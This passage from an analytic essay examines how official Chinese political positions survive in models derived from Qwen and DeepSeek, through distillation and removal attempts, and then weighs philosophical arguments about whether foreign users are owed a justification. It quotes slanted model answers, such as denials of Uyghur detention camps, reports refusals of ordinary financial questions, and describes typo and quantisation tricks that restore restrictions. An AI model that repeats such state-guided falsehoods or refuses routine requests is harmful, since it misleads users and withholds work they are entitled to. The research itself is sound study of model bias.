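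The derivatives' answers are better evidence. The model that scored 11.0 per cent answered a question about Taiwan by citing the Chinese constitution and describing the island as "an inseparable part of China". The model that scored 35.7 per cent described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company would have had little apparent reason to train its model to give either answer.

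Neither answer, at least in translation, contains any of the phrases that Ito and Takaguchi searched for, so their count probably missed guided answers like these, possibly many of them. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 prompts that triggered political restrictions in DeepSeek-R1 but not in other models. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. A derivative could score zero for refusals and still repeat such statements. But Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers, and concluded that two of the four derivatives had lost a considerable part of their political character.

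Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why those two had changed more than the others, since all four had received further training on Japanese text. The difference may depend on which version of Qwen each developer started from. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models both as a base model and in a version post-trained as an assistant. If post-training adds much of the political guidance, as the comparison of DeepSeek's models suggests, a company that starts from the base version has less to remove. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the derivatives' names, so readers can't check whether this explains the difference.

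The test is also weak evidence of what answers Japanese users get, because they would normally write in Japanese. Further training on Japanese text might change a model's answers in Japanese without changing its Chinese answers much.

### Chatbots in Japanese, Malay and Luganda

The China Media Project has tested derivatives in the languages of their intended users. As with its work on Kimi, asking a few questions up to three times each can show that an official position has survived in a particular product, but not how often a user would encounter it.

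Colville and colleagues tested a model that Abeja, a listed Japanese company, built on Qwen2.5. When they asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, they eventually got an answer in Chinese. Across three attempts, the model briefly listed the allegations along with the Chinese government's denials. In one reply, it said it had been developed by Alibaba Cloud and was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

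The model's answers about the islands that both Japan and China claim depended on which names the researchers used. When they used only the Japanese name, Senkaku, the answer acknowledged Japanese occupation. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer stated that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times.

The switch into Chinese and the mention of Alibaba suggest that these answers came from the base model rather than from Abeja's training. Abeja intends its small models for uses such as offline work in factories and offices, where few people will ask about Xinjiang. But Japan's economy ministry has given the company 100 million yen in grants to develop models, and according to Ito and Takaguchi, government-backed projects have registered some Japanese derivatives of Chinese models as "domestic base models". A buyer could easily take that label to mean that the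 model's answers reflect Japanese views.

NurAI is a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. Zetrix, the Malaysian company that runs the country's e-government services, built it on DeepSeek-V3. Colville and colleagues asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country" and got a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. In Malay, it declined to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, saying that involvement with certain groups "may have security implications".

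NurAI is weaker evidence of inheritance than Abeja's model. DeepSeek staff helped build it, and Zetrix runs a joint AI centre with an enterprise owned by a Chinese provincial government, so this was not a foreign developer working alone. Some of the official material may also have come from news articles rather than the weights. When NurAI answered questions about China's human rights reputation, the only sources it showed were two Indonesian news outlets that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. The effect of the spelling mistake is stronger evidence, since a developer would have no reason to make NurAI's history of Taiwan depend on an apostrophe, although the two replies may have differed by chance.

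The Ugandan chatbot, Sunflower, is a joint project of the government and a non-profit called Sunbird AI, which built it on Qwen3 to translate and write in local languages. The China Media Project questioned it in Luganda, asking each question three times. Sunflower gave balanced answers about Taiwan's history and international politics. But it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticizing the country's human rights record, and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Two of its three replies about competition between Chinese and Ugandan businesses mentioned only benefits, such as jobs and experience. The third added that Ugandan entrepreneurs had to work harder to survive.

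Some of this may be general deference to those in power. Sunflower also defended the high salaries of Uganda's members of parliament, which Alibaba's own Qwen models readily describe as controversial. Something other than Chinese training therefore made Sunflower more deferential, and it may also have softened the model's answers about China. Asking the same questions about China of a Luganda-speaking model not derived from a Chinese one would help separate the two causes, but the China Media Project reports no such comparison.

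Colville and colleagues found that a version of Singapore's Sea-Lion built on Qwen3 repeated official Chinese positions in some languages but not in others. In all, they tested models from ten companies, including both original Chinese models and derivatives, and found none completely free of official guidance. That standard is demanding because a model fails it with one slanted answer.

Together with the Japanese count, these tests show that official positions can survive further training, even when the developer had no wish to keep them. But survival is far from certain, since two of the four Japanese derivatives had lost most visible signs of those positions. No study has yet measured how often they survive across derivatives in general, and the large majority of Qwen's many thousands of derivatives have not been tested for political positions.

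### Distillation from a Chinese teacher

In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether political restrictions pass from a Chinese teacher model to its student model. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the results in a post called *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

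CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a subject sensitive in China with a comparable one from elsewhere. One pair compared the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched those that people gave to a sample of 96 answers. A model that handles all famines and massacres poorly should do equally badly on both prompts in a pair, so a gap between the two suggests a restriction specific to China.

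On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was about 45 points. Every student model that CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's outputs had a gap within one point of that of the American model it started from. The DeepSeek reply denying any evidence of Uyghur detention camps also came from this study. According to Semafor, a student model said in answer to the same question that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

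Several readers of Gorlla's post found the result unsurprising because the training material contained nothing sensitive about China, and one compared it to training a model on forestry and then looking for censorship. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result but that companies and officials needed data, and that most businesses distill models for one narrow task. But a model can pick up traits from material that never mentions them. In experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. CTGT was testing whether political restrictions could spread the same way, and in this case they did not.

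The study covers one teacher, one family of students and one task, and according to Semafor it does not establish why the restrictions failed to carry over. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models. Gorlla told Semafor that firms in regulated industries hesitate to use models derived from Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT's interest is less direct because the models it sells do not use Chinese models. It has also published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so sceptics can repeat the test.

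By contrast, Ko cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused requests on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The China Media Project (2025) tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian start-up had trained on R1's outputs. Asked about Taiwan, the model recommended an open mind and respect for different perspectives, then immediately stated that the island is an integral part of Chinese territory.

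These cases differ from CTGT's in the base model. Colville and colleagues describe Bespoke Labs' models as built from both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the answer about Taiwan could have come from the Qwen weights rather than the R1 outputs. A shared base may also make subliminal learning easier. In the experiments with owls and similar traits, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model family. Gorlla expects transfer to be most likely when a Chinese teacher trains a student with a Chinese base, and CTGT plans to test Qwen next.

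The base model cannot fully explain the restriction, because DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter model on Meta's Llama. The training content probably matters more. DeepSeek chose the examples for its own distilled models and had a reason to make them acceptable in China, whereas CTGT used only financial problems. A student model can copy its teacher's refusals if they are among the examples, whatever its base. Even so, the Llama-based model gives false answers on sensitive subjects much less often than R1 does, so some of the restriction may not have carried over to it.

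A model trained on a teacher model's answers can pick up traits the developer did not want to copy, even when the two models have different bases. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports an experiment with the American model OLMo. After training on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, OLMo named OpenAI as its employer in seven of eight replies to one question. Training on answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 led it to name Anthropic just as often, but answers from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. What a model says about its maker is very different from what it says about Taiwan, but the experiment suggests that transfer between unrelated models depends on the teacher.

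For premise 3, this means that if a bank distils a Chinese model into an American one to price options, the American model probably inherits very little of the mandated values. A company has much more reason to worry if it trains a general chatbot on the same Chinese model's answers, including those on history and politics.

### Removing the restrictions on purpose

Some developers have tried to remove the restrictions directly. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025 and named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity said it had hired experts to examine DeepSeek-R1, and it retrained the model on material about 300 subjects that the Chinese state censors.

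*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the retraining widened the range of subjects R1 would discuss without making it worse overall. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes other altered versions of R1 that also refuse less and keep most of their ability. It concludes that R1's censorship is neither a surface layer that is easy to remove nor an essential part of the model.

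Guided answers seem harder to remove. When the China Media Project tried the free version of R1 1776, its English answers on most disputed subjects were more nuanced than the original model's, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still included the claim that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". The answer on Xinjiang was that the Chinese government had done an excellent job and that foreign forces had made false accusations.

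Part of this tilt might appear in any model that answers in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. But R1 1776's answer used the foreign ministry's own phrases, which looks more like a remnant of DeepSeek's training than an effect of language alone.

Developers may not notice the guidance. A developer who sees a refusal knows that something is wrong and can check whether the refusal has gone, but a guided answer looks like a success because the model has answered. Colville and colleagues found such guidance in versions of DeepSeek that developers had advertised as uncensored.

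A correction may also fail to last. Colville and colleagues cite evidence from Rager and colleagues that quantising a retrained model to run on cheaper hardware can bring back restrictions that retraining had removed. They also saw some retrained models return to official positions when a sensitive question contained a typing error. A company that tested its model only before quantising it, and only with correctly spelled questions, could miss both problems.

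### What removal costs a small developer

Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model's weights, correcting them is left to whoever uses them next, and even rich companies have declined to do it. In January 2025 Nvidia began offering DeepSeek-R1 to businesses through its own software, at $4,500 a year per chip. The China Media Project found no sign of retraining in the trial version, which produced the claim that Taiwan's "reunification" with China was unstoppable. Nvidia's product information described trustworthy AI as a responsibility shared with developers, which left customers to adapt the model themselves.

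A small developer has fewer means than Nvidia and often less reason to act. Colville and colleagues say she would need time, significant resources and a knowledge of China that most developers lack. Computing may be the easiest part to buy. Someone must also decide which subjects to cover, write or find reliable answers, and read the results closely enough to notice a slanted one. Perplexity prepared material on 300 subjects, but the model's answers in Chinese stayed largely the same. A tutoring company with customers in four languages would have to check all four and repeat the work whenever it moved to a newer base model.

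She must also remove the political restrictions without removing the protective ones, which takes more care than deleting both. Many people offer versions of Chinese models without refusals, and one of these is the second most downloaded derivative of a popular small Qwen2.5 model. But a model that discusses Tiananmen Square because its refusals were removed indiscriminately may also explain how to make explosives, which no school could accept.

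In Europe, the law may add to the cost of retraining. Colville and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts an existing model into use has lighter duties than one that provides its own. A company that substantially retrains a model can take on the provider's heavier duties, which bring more paperwork and expense. The Act may therefore discourage the retraining that would remove official positions, although lawmakers probably did not have Chinese propaganda in mind when they wrote it.

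Developers could share these costs. Perplexity published the weights of R1 1776, so anyone could build on its corrections instead of repeating them. Colville and colleagues suggest that European developers use the EU's free computing time to retrain Chinese models thoroughly and release the results. That would help a company working in English or German much more than one working in Luganda. Sunbird's chief executive said at Sunflower's launch that big technology companies would not cover Uganda's languages because they saw no money in them. If so, they are also unlikely to pay for correcting a Chinese model's answers in those languages, which would leave that work to Sunbird.

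## When an effect on outsiders needs to be justified to them

Official Chinese positions reach some people outside China through downloaded model weights. According to Premise 4, someone owes these people a justification, just as a country owes one to neighbours whose river it pollutes, but not to foreigners whose coffee it makes more expensive. Political philosophers have proposed three tests for when a justification is owed: whether a decision affects people's interests, whether a state coerces them, and whether someone holds unchecked power over them.

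Most of their work is about who should have a vote or some other say in a decision, but premise 4 requires only a justification that outsiders could accept. Abizadeh (2008) explains the difference in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*. Under liberal theories, a state must be able to justify its use of power to everyone subject to it, while democratic theories also require that those people take part in the process.

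A few examples help to compare the tests. A programmer in Toronto uses a downloaded Qwen model to find bugs in code and never asks it about politics. The student in Nairobi uses a study chatbot without knowing which model it runs on. Her situation is realistic. Colville and colleagues report that start-ups in Kenya have built chatbots on open Chinese models, and the licences rarely require them to tell users. The developer of her chatbot chose the model and knows where it came from.

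The fourth person is a Uyghur exile in Munich who has never used a Chinese model, but her colleagues may ask one about Xinjiang and be told that the detention camps never existed. She gave up her Chinese citizenship for German citizenship, so she counts as an outsider.

### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the maxim, in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence the project.

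The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that implication. A decision affects different people depending on which option wins, so we can't know before the vote whom it will affect. Including everyone it might affect avoids this problem, but nearly everyone would then have a vote. Goodin concludes, according to Fung and Gray, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In a later paper, in Bowman's edited volume *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), he argues that drawing electorates by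 territory made sense when people dealt mainly with their neighbours, but that the same reasoning supports extending the vote across borders now that they regularly deal with people far away.

All four people pass Goodin's test. The exile has a serious interest in what others believe about her people, and the student has one in learning what happened in Xinjiang. The developer may have to spend time and money correcting the model. Even the programmer might one day ask for a list of countries and get one that omits Taiwan. But the foreign coffee drinkers pass too, so we cannot use the test to identify which effects need a justification.

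*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes a related objection. It argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that on this reading the principle cannot serve its original purpose of settling the boundaries of democratic groups. The principle also covers far more than value mandates, since an American company's decisions about its models affect the student in Nairobi just as Alibaba's do.

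A narrower version of the all-affected principle might work better. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) say a complete version must specify which interests count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. If only probable effects on important interests counted, the exile would still qualify, but the programmer and the coffee drinkers would not. The remedy can also be weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray mention requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect others, and giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them.

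The most modest form of the principle is what they call a "tripwire". A decision that harms someone's important interests is a reason to investigate if she has no influence over it. The investigation may show that a different theory explains the problem better, for example as a violation of a basic right. This version is easy to accept, and it would clearly flag the exile's case, but it does not explain what makes an effect require justification.

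### People a state coerces

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Abizadeh bases his version on personal autonomy, as the philosopher Joseph Raz describes it. An autonomous person can form and pursue her own projects, has an adequate range of worthwhile options, and is independent, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will by coercion or manipulation. Coercion always invades independence, even when it leaves her plenty of options. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Abizadeh applies this to borders. A state that threatens to use force against anyone who enters without permission also threatens foreigners, so it owes them a say in its border policy.

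The political philosopher David Miller replies in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls only prevent people from doing something, and that prevention need not undermine their autonomy. One of his examples is a Scottish landowner whose armed guards keep people off a remote island. Tourists lose one destination but still have many others.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) answers by changing another of Miller's examples. In the original, Jane says she will not go out with Peter if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant, which is hardly coercion. In Abizadeh's version, she threatens to kill him if he goes there. He can still go to every other restaurant in town, but she is clearly coercing him. Laws against murder also merely prevent people from doing something, so Abizadeh thinks Miller would have to exempt them from democratic justification.

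Abizadeh's argument is stronger than Miller's, but that hardly matters for exported models, because their disagreement is about threats of force. China does not threaten a student in Nairobi with force for asking about Xinjiang. If her chatbot refuses to answer, she can ask another one without risking punishment. Liu and colleagues observe that political restrictions can operate wherever a model runs, without the state reaching foreign users directly.

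Chinese law coerces Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and the models they make then affect her. But if that made her subject to Chinese law, a Chinese safety rule for toys would make foreign children who play with those toys subject to it too.

James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, limits the principle further, arguing that a state owes democratic justification only to people whom it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. For example, James cycles past a prison without being subject to its guards, and would become subject to them only by being sentenced or by asking to visit. Even if using a downloaded model counted as subjection, the user could end it by deleting the file.

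None of the four people, including the exile, passes this test. If Chinese officials threatened her relatives in Xinjiang to keep her quiet, they would be coercing her, but that would be a separate act from building official positions into a model.

Abizadeh's principle covers only coercion, but Raz's account refers to manipulation, which might support a broader principle. A guided answer that leaves out the camps could weaken the student's independence, because someone else has chosen what she takes into account. But manipulation usually involves an intention to steer someone, and the evidence that Chinese officials intend to steer foreign students through exported models is weak.

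The main objection to the coercion test is that it excludes too much. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't coerce the people living downstream, but most people think its government owes those residents an explanation. It is also hard to say who is subject to a law. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious difficulties in even the most credible account of this, and concludes that the all-affected principle must supplement it.

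### People under someone's unchecked power

A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere with them that they cannot check, whether or not that power is used. The classic case is a slave with a kind owner. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes a definition by Philip Pettit, whose account of freedom Young adapted, that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the second's choices.

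The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses a bicycle to illustrate several forms of interference. Someone could destroy the bicycle, slash a tyre so that the owner has to repair it before riding, or convince her that only idiots ride bicycles. A refusal is most like the slashed tyre, because the student can still write about the petition in Dalian but has to find help elsewhere. A guided answer is more like convincing the owner that only idiots ride bicycles, because it misrepresents the student's options.

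For Pettit, domination also requires an agent who holds the power. On this account, a downloaded model leaves its foreign users less exposed to the Chinese state than a hosted service with the same restrictions. If the student uses Moonshot's website, the company can change the model's answers at any time, and Chinese officials can press it to do so. Once a developer in Nairobi has saved a copy of the weights, neither the company nor the officials can alter that copy. It may still contain official positions, but the developer now has power over the student's answers. She can retrain the model, replace it or change its instructions without telling anyone.

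Some theorists hold that social systems and norms can dominate people even when no particular agent does. On that view, the student might have a complaint about an arrangement in which companies build models under one state's rules and people everywhere rely on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that systems only make it possible for agents to dominate people.

Chinese companies and officials do have power over future versions. A developer who relies on each new release of Qwen depends on Alibaba's decisions and on rules that Beijing may change. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends his theory to whole peoples, arguing that neither other states nor multinational companies should dominate them. If Kenya's schools and ministries relied on one family of Chinese models and could not afford to replace it, this concern would apply to Kenyans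 as a people.

How much power anyone has over a user depends partly on how easily she can leave. On one influential account, such power requires dependence, meaning that leaving the relationship would be unreasonably hard. The programmer can probably switch models in an afternoon, though a company like DoorDash might need months. The developer can also switch, with some difficulty, and knows what she would be leaving.

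The student can open another chatbot on her phone, but she needs a reason to. A refusal gives her one, while a guided answer may not, and she can't be suspicious of a Chinese base model if she doesn't know her chatbot uses one. A pupil whose school provides only one homework app has less choice, and someone who needs answers in Luganda may have less still. Some users therefore have a complaint of domination that others lack, even when they receive the same answer.

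Critics object that unchecked power to interfere is everywhere. A strong man could overpower most of the people he meets, and a persuasive one could talk a gullible neighbour out of his savings. If such power counts as domination, so does the power every search engine and textbook publisher has over its users. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke responds that domination depends on the unequal standing that laws and customs give people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with the case of a man who has just escaped slavery and robs an elderly slave owner. The robber briefly has power over the owner, but he is still the one whom society leaves unprotected.

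On Gädeke's view, the exile has a stronger complaint than the student, because a model that denies the camps existed also denies what Uyghurs say happened to them. But German law protects the exile, and German newspapers can report what she says, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the model's answers alone give her inferior standing in Munich.

### What the exile cannot avoid

The table shows how the tests apply to the four people, counting only probable effects on important interests in the first column.

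| Person | Affected in an important interest | Coerced by the Chinese state | Dominated through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer in Toronto | No | No | No |
| Student in Nairobi | Yes, if she asks about China | No | Possibly, if she cannot recognise a slanted answer or easily switch |
| Developer in Nairobi | Perhaps, if corrections are costly | No | Unlikely while she has other models to choose from |
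| Uyghur exile in Munich | Yes | No | Only on a view based on unequal standing |

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that nobody has to use a Chinese model. This largely answers any complaint the programmer might have. It may also answer the developer's complaint, depending on what she consents to by choosing the model. But it does not answer the exile's complaint at all, because she is harmed by other people's use of the model.

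Colville and colleagues give an example of a subtler harm, in which they asked Kimi K2 Thinking to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The downloadable model recommended none. In all six attempts, the chatbot on Moonshot's international website listed a study tour of southern Xinjiang first, followed by one international programme that varied between attempts. It attributed the tour to a Hong Kong university and did not mention the other organiser, Beijing Normal University, which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on communication with foreigners. The researchers could not establish a definite link between the Hong Kong university and the provincial government. When they asked about Tibetan or Taiwanese programmes, the chatbot suggested several international sources.

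If the exile ran a Uyghur cultural centre, she could lose visitors this way and never find out why. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. The exile is worse off than that user because she is not part of the conversation.

None of the three tests fully explains her complaint. A simpler explanation is that people who spread damaging falsehoods about others owe them a justification, with or without coercion or domination. This supports premise 4 firmly when a model's answer denies that the camps existed, less when the answer is accurate but selective, and very little when the answer is a refusal to help with a petition. It is also unclear how often exported models produce such falsehoods.

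### Textbooks, broadcasts and rivers

Three older cases illustrate how responsibility for effects abroad can vary, although a judgement about any of them need not apply to AI.

Suppose a government prints a history textbook for its own schools and offers free copies to schools in Kenya. The cover names the ministry that published it, and a head teacher there can read the book, compare it with others and decline it. The government may owe Kenyan readers honesty, but it has little reason to justify its curriculum to them. The developer in Nairobi is in a similar position to the head teacher, except that she cannot read every answer a model might give before adopting it.

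A radio broadcast meant for listeners at home can also reach listeners abroad, but the station announces its name and they can switch it off. The student would be in a similar position if she used Moonshot's own website. But her chatbot is more like a local station whose own presenter reads out foreign news bulletins. Most listeners would expect the local station to say where the bulletins came from, so part of the duty to explain falls on the developer in Nairobi rather than on anyone in China.

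A polluted river is different because people downstream cannot switch it off, and the factory's profits go to people upstream. The exile's case is the closest to the river, since false answers about her people can reach her colleagues whatever she does. But pollution flows downstream without anyone there helping it, whereas a false answer reaches Munich only after someone chooses to run the model and someone else asks it a question. The Chinese state would therefore share responsibility with the people who run the model, while a polluter usually has no one downstream to share it with.

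### How often users meet a restriction

An effect may need little justification if it is small enough. One of the lowest measured refusal rates comes from finance. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models 2,967 questions about details such as revenue, cash flow and legal form in the annual reports of companies around the world. The eight models from Chinese providers refused in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08 per cent), and the other models never refused.

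Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of the 18 refusals. Each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The questions were about things like revenue growth. GLM 5 refused to answer about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

We can infer little about the downloaded weights from these refusals, because they came from the providers' service filters. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary, so Spörer did not include them in the 18. Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. An analyst running the weights on her own machine might never encounter any of these refusals.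 Spörer also did not test for political slant, so the figure does not cover guided answers.

Liu and colleagues found the other extreme, an 86 per cent refusal rate for English requests about political activity in China, though this may also partly reflect service filters. How often a user encounters a restriction depends mostly on the subject of her questions. Suppose one in a thousand of the student's questions concerns a sensitive subject in Chinese politics, and her chatbot refuses or slants half of its answers to them. She would then encounter a restriction about once in 2,000 questions. If she were writing a thesis on Xinjiang, she could encounter one every day. The programmer will probably never encounter one, which is a good reason to leave him out of premise 4.

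A restriction can also matter without blocking anything completely. Liu and colleagues cite research by Roberts showing that Chinese censorship works through friction, which makes information harder to get. Determined people can still find it, but many others are deterred. Having to switch to another chatbot could deter the student in the same way, and with an essay due in the morning, they may choose an easier subject.

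### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

A guided answer misleads the student only if she believes it, and there is little evidence on whether users do. Colville and colleagues say that research on how chatbots influence people's views and decisions, such as how they vote, has just begun. Experiments have found that chatbots instructed to argue for a political position can shift people's opinions. The student's situation is different, because she is asking for her own purposes and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade her.

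The tests of Chinese models described so far, by Pan and Xu, Lim and Röttger, CAISI, and Liu and colleagues, examined what the models wrote. They show what a user abroad might read, but they did not measure how reading it affects her beliefs, so they provide no effect size for persuasion.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask students in Kenya what they believe about Xinjiang, then randomly assign them to study the subject with a downloaded Kimi model or with a version retrained to remove the official positions. They would ask the same questions immediately afterwards and a month later. A third group should use ordinary web search, because even a model that repeats the official positions might leave students better informed than they would be without it.

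The result is hard to predict. A guided answer might change beliefs less than a chatbot built to persuade, because it doesn't press the point, or it might change them more, because the student doesn't realise there is a point to resist. Part of premise 4 does not depend on the result, since a refusal deprives her of help whatever she believes.

### One user's error and shared knowledge

If one student learns something false about Xinjiang from a chatbot, a teacher or a newspaper can correct it. The problem is greater if ten thousand students use chatbots built on the same weights, because many of them may learn the same version of events with the same omissions. People who share a mistake are less likely to notice it than people who have made different mistakes, who can often correct one another. Others then read what these students write, so the mistake can spread.

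Some of that writing may also be used to train later AI models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which found that training data includes text from state-controlled media and that training on it can make a model more favourable to the institutions and leaders those media promote. Text written with a Chinese model could plausibly have a similar effect on later models, including American ones, if enough of it were published online, though the study does not test this.

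Harm to shared knowledge weakens the reply that the student can use another model, because she would still read what people using the original model write. But it also brings back the main difficulty with the all-affected principle, because when a small harm is spread across nearly everyone, it is hard to say who in particular could demand a justification.

The harm may also be slight in English at present. Qwen-3 wrote entirely favourable English texts about China roughly as often as the American models did, and readers of English have many other sources. The concern is greater in languages with few sources and few capable models. If most new writing about China in Luganda came from chatbots built on a single Chinese model, readers would have much less to check it against.

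## Whether free adoption answers the argument

Nobody has to use a Chinese model. A developer who dislikes Qwen's answers about Taiwan can pick another model, or download Qwen and try to train those answers out of it. If people abroad encounter official Chinese positions only because someone there chose the model, it is hard to see why China should owe them a justification.

Supporters of open weights go further, arguing that a downloadable model leaves other countries freer than they would be if they rented services from abroad, because no foreign company can change or withdraw a saved copy. Foong Chee Mun, who heads YTL AI Labs in Malaysia, told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that creators of closed systems will always control them. Malaysia and similar countries want "sovereign AI", adapted to their own social and political conditions. Foong said that for their governments,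 "open-source is something that you can control".

Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at a Kenyan university, makes a similar case in The Standard's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*. Nderu wants African institutions to treat the models as "scaffolding". The institutions would use them to train researchers, build datasets and develop tests in African languages, and would eventually produce systems that Africans own and govern.

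Cost is also part of the case. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model for JibuDocs, which turns paper records into a searchable database. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he spent about $25,000 on development and maintenance, and he thinks a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an obvious interest in the story, but *توسع الذكاء الاصطناعي الصيني في أفريقيا يثير قلق «وادي السيليكون» الأميركي*, by Mozur, Satariano and colleagues, gives the same figures, which are Simons's own estimates. African developers told Mozur and colleagues that the choice was between owning and renting.

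Chinese officials say much the same. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China would provide AI as an "international public good". Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* quotes China's embassy in Australia crediting DeepSeek with the "democratization" of AI. Democratisation in this sense means that more people can use the technology, not that they have a say in what Alibaba trains it to answer. American critics concede part of the case. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, the chairs of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee accepted that Chinese open weights offer an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers".

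The objection challenges premise 4. If everyone abroad whom the mandate affects had freely accepted its effects, nobody would be left to demand a justification. So it matters who chose the model and what they knew. But even if the objection succeeded completely, it would not show that self-determination justifies the mandate's effects abroad. If Simons has no complaint, that is because he chose the model, not because the Chinese people decided anything on his behalf.

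### What developers agree to

Many developers know about the censorship and don't mind. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes a member of a DeepSeek forum who wrote that China's "internal matters are not mine". Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use AI for questions like "Where is my order?", not questions about Taiwan. A developer who uses a model to track parcels, knowing that it won't discuss Tiananmen Square, has accepted the restriction and has no grounds for complaint.

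These developers, however, mostly know about the refusals. ChinaFile describes a test in which researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek-R1. The model gave no answer to fewer than 2 per cent of them, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have found little wrong. But more than 11 per cent of its answers did not match either the question or the reasoning that the model had written out beforehand.

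The freedom to inspect an open-weight model is also limited, because nobody can find an opinion about Tibet by looking through a trillion numbers. A developer can only ask the model questions, and has to know which ones to ask. Ernest Mwebaze, who developed the Ugandan chatbot Sunflower, tested several models, including tools from Meta and Google, before choosing Qwen, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). He told Xinhua that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. This was a well-informed choice of a language model for Uganda, but none of his stated reasons concerns Qwen's answers about China, the subject on which the China Media Project found Sunflower's answers one-sided.

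Changing those answers takes money as well as knowledge. Simons's budget was $25,000, and he had no reason to spend any of it on changing answers about Taiwan, because his customers are searching legal files. *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI*, a China Media Project article in Lingua Sinica, describes such work as mostly too expensive for the Global South but also includes a counterexample. The Indian company Krutrim offered developers a version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered sensitive questions about China in detail, and it charged them very little. But Krutrim belongs to Ola, the group that dominates ride-hailing in India, and few start-ups in Nairobi have a parent company that large.

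Simons seems to have had a real choice, despite a price gap of forty to one. An offer does not become coercive because the other offers are worse, and no Chinese company set the price of Claude. But the gap does affect what we can infer from his decision. He has put up with a fault that hardly affects him, and has not endorsed the Chinese government's view of Taiwan any more than a commuter who takes the only bus to work has endorsed the advertisements on its side.

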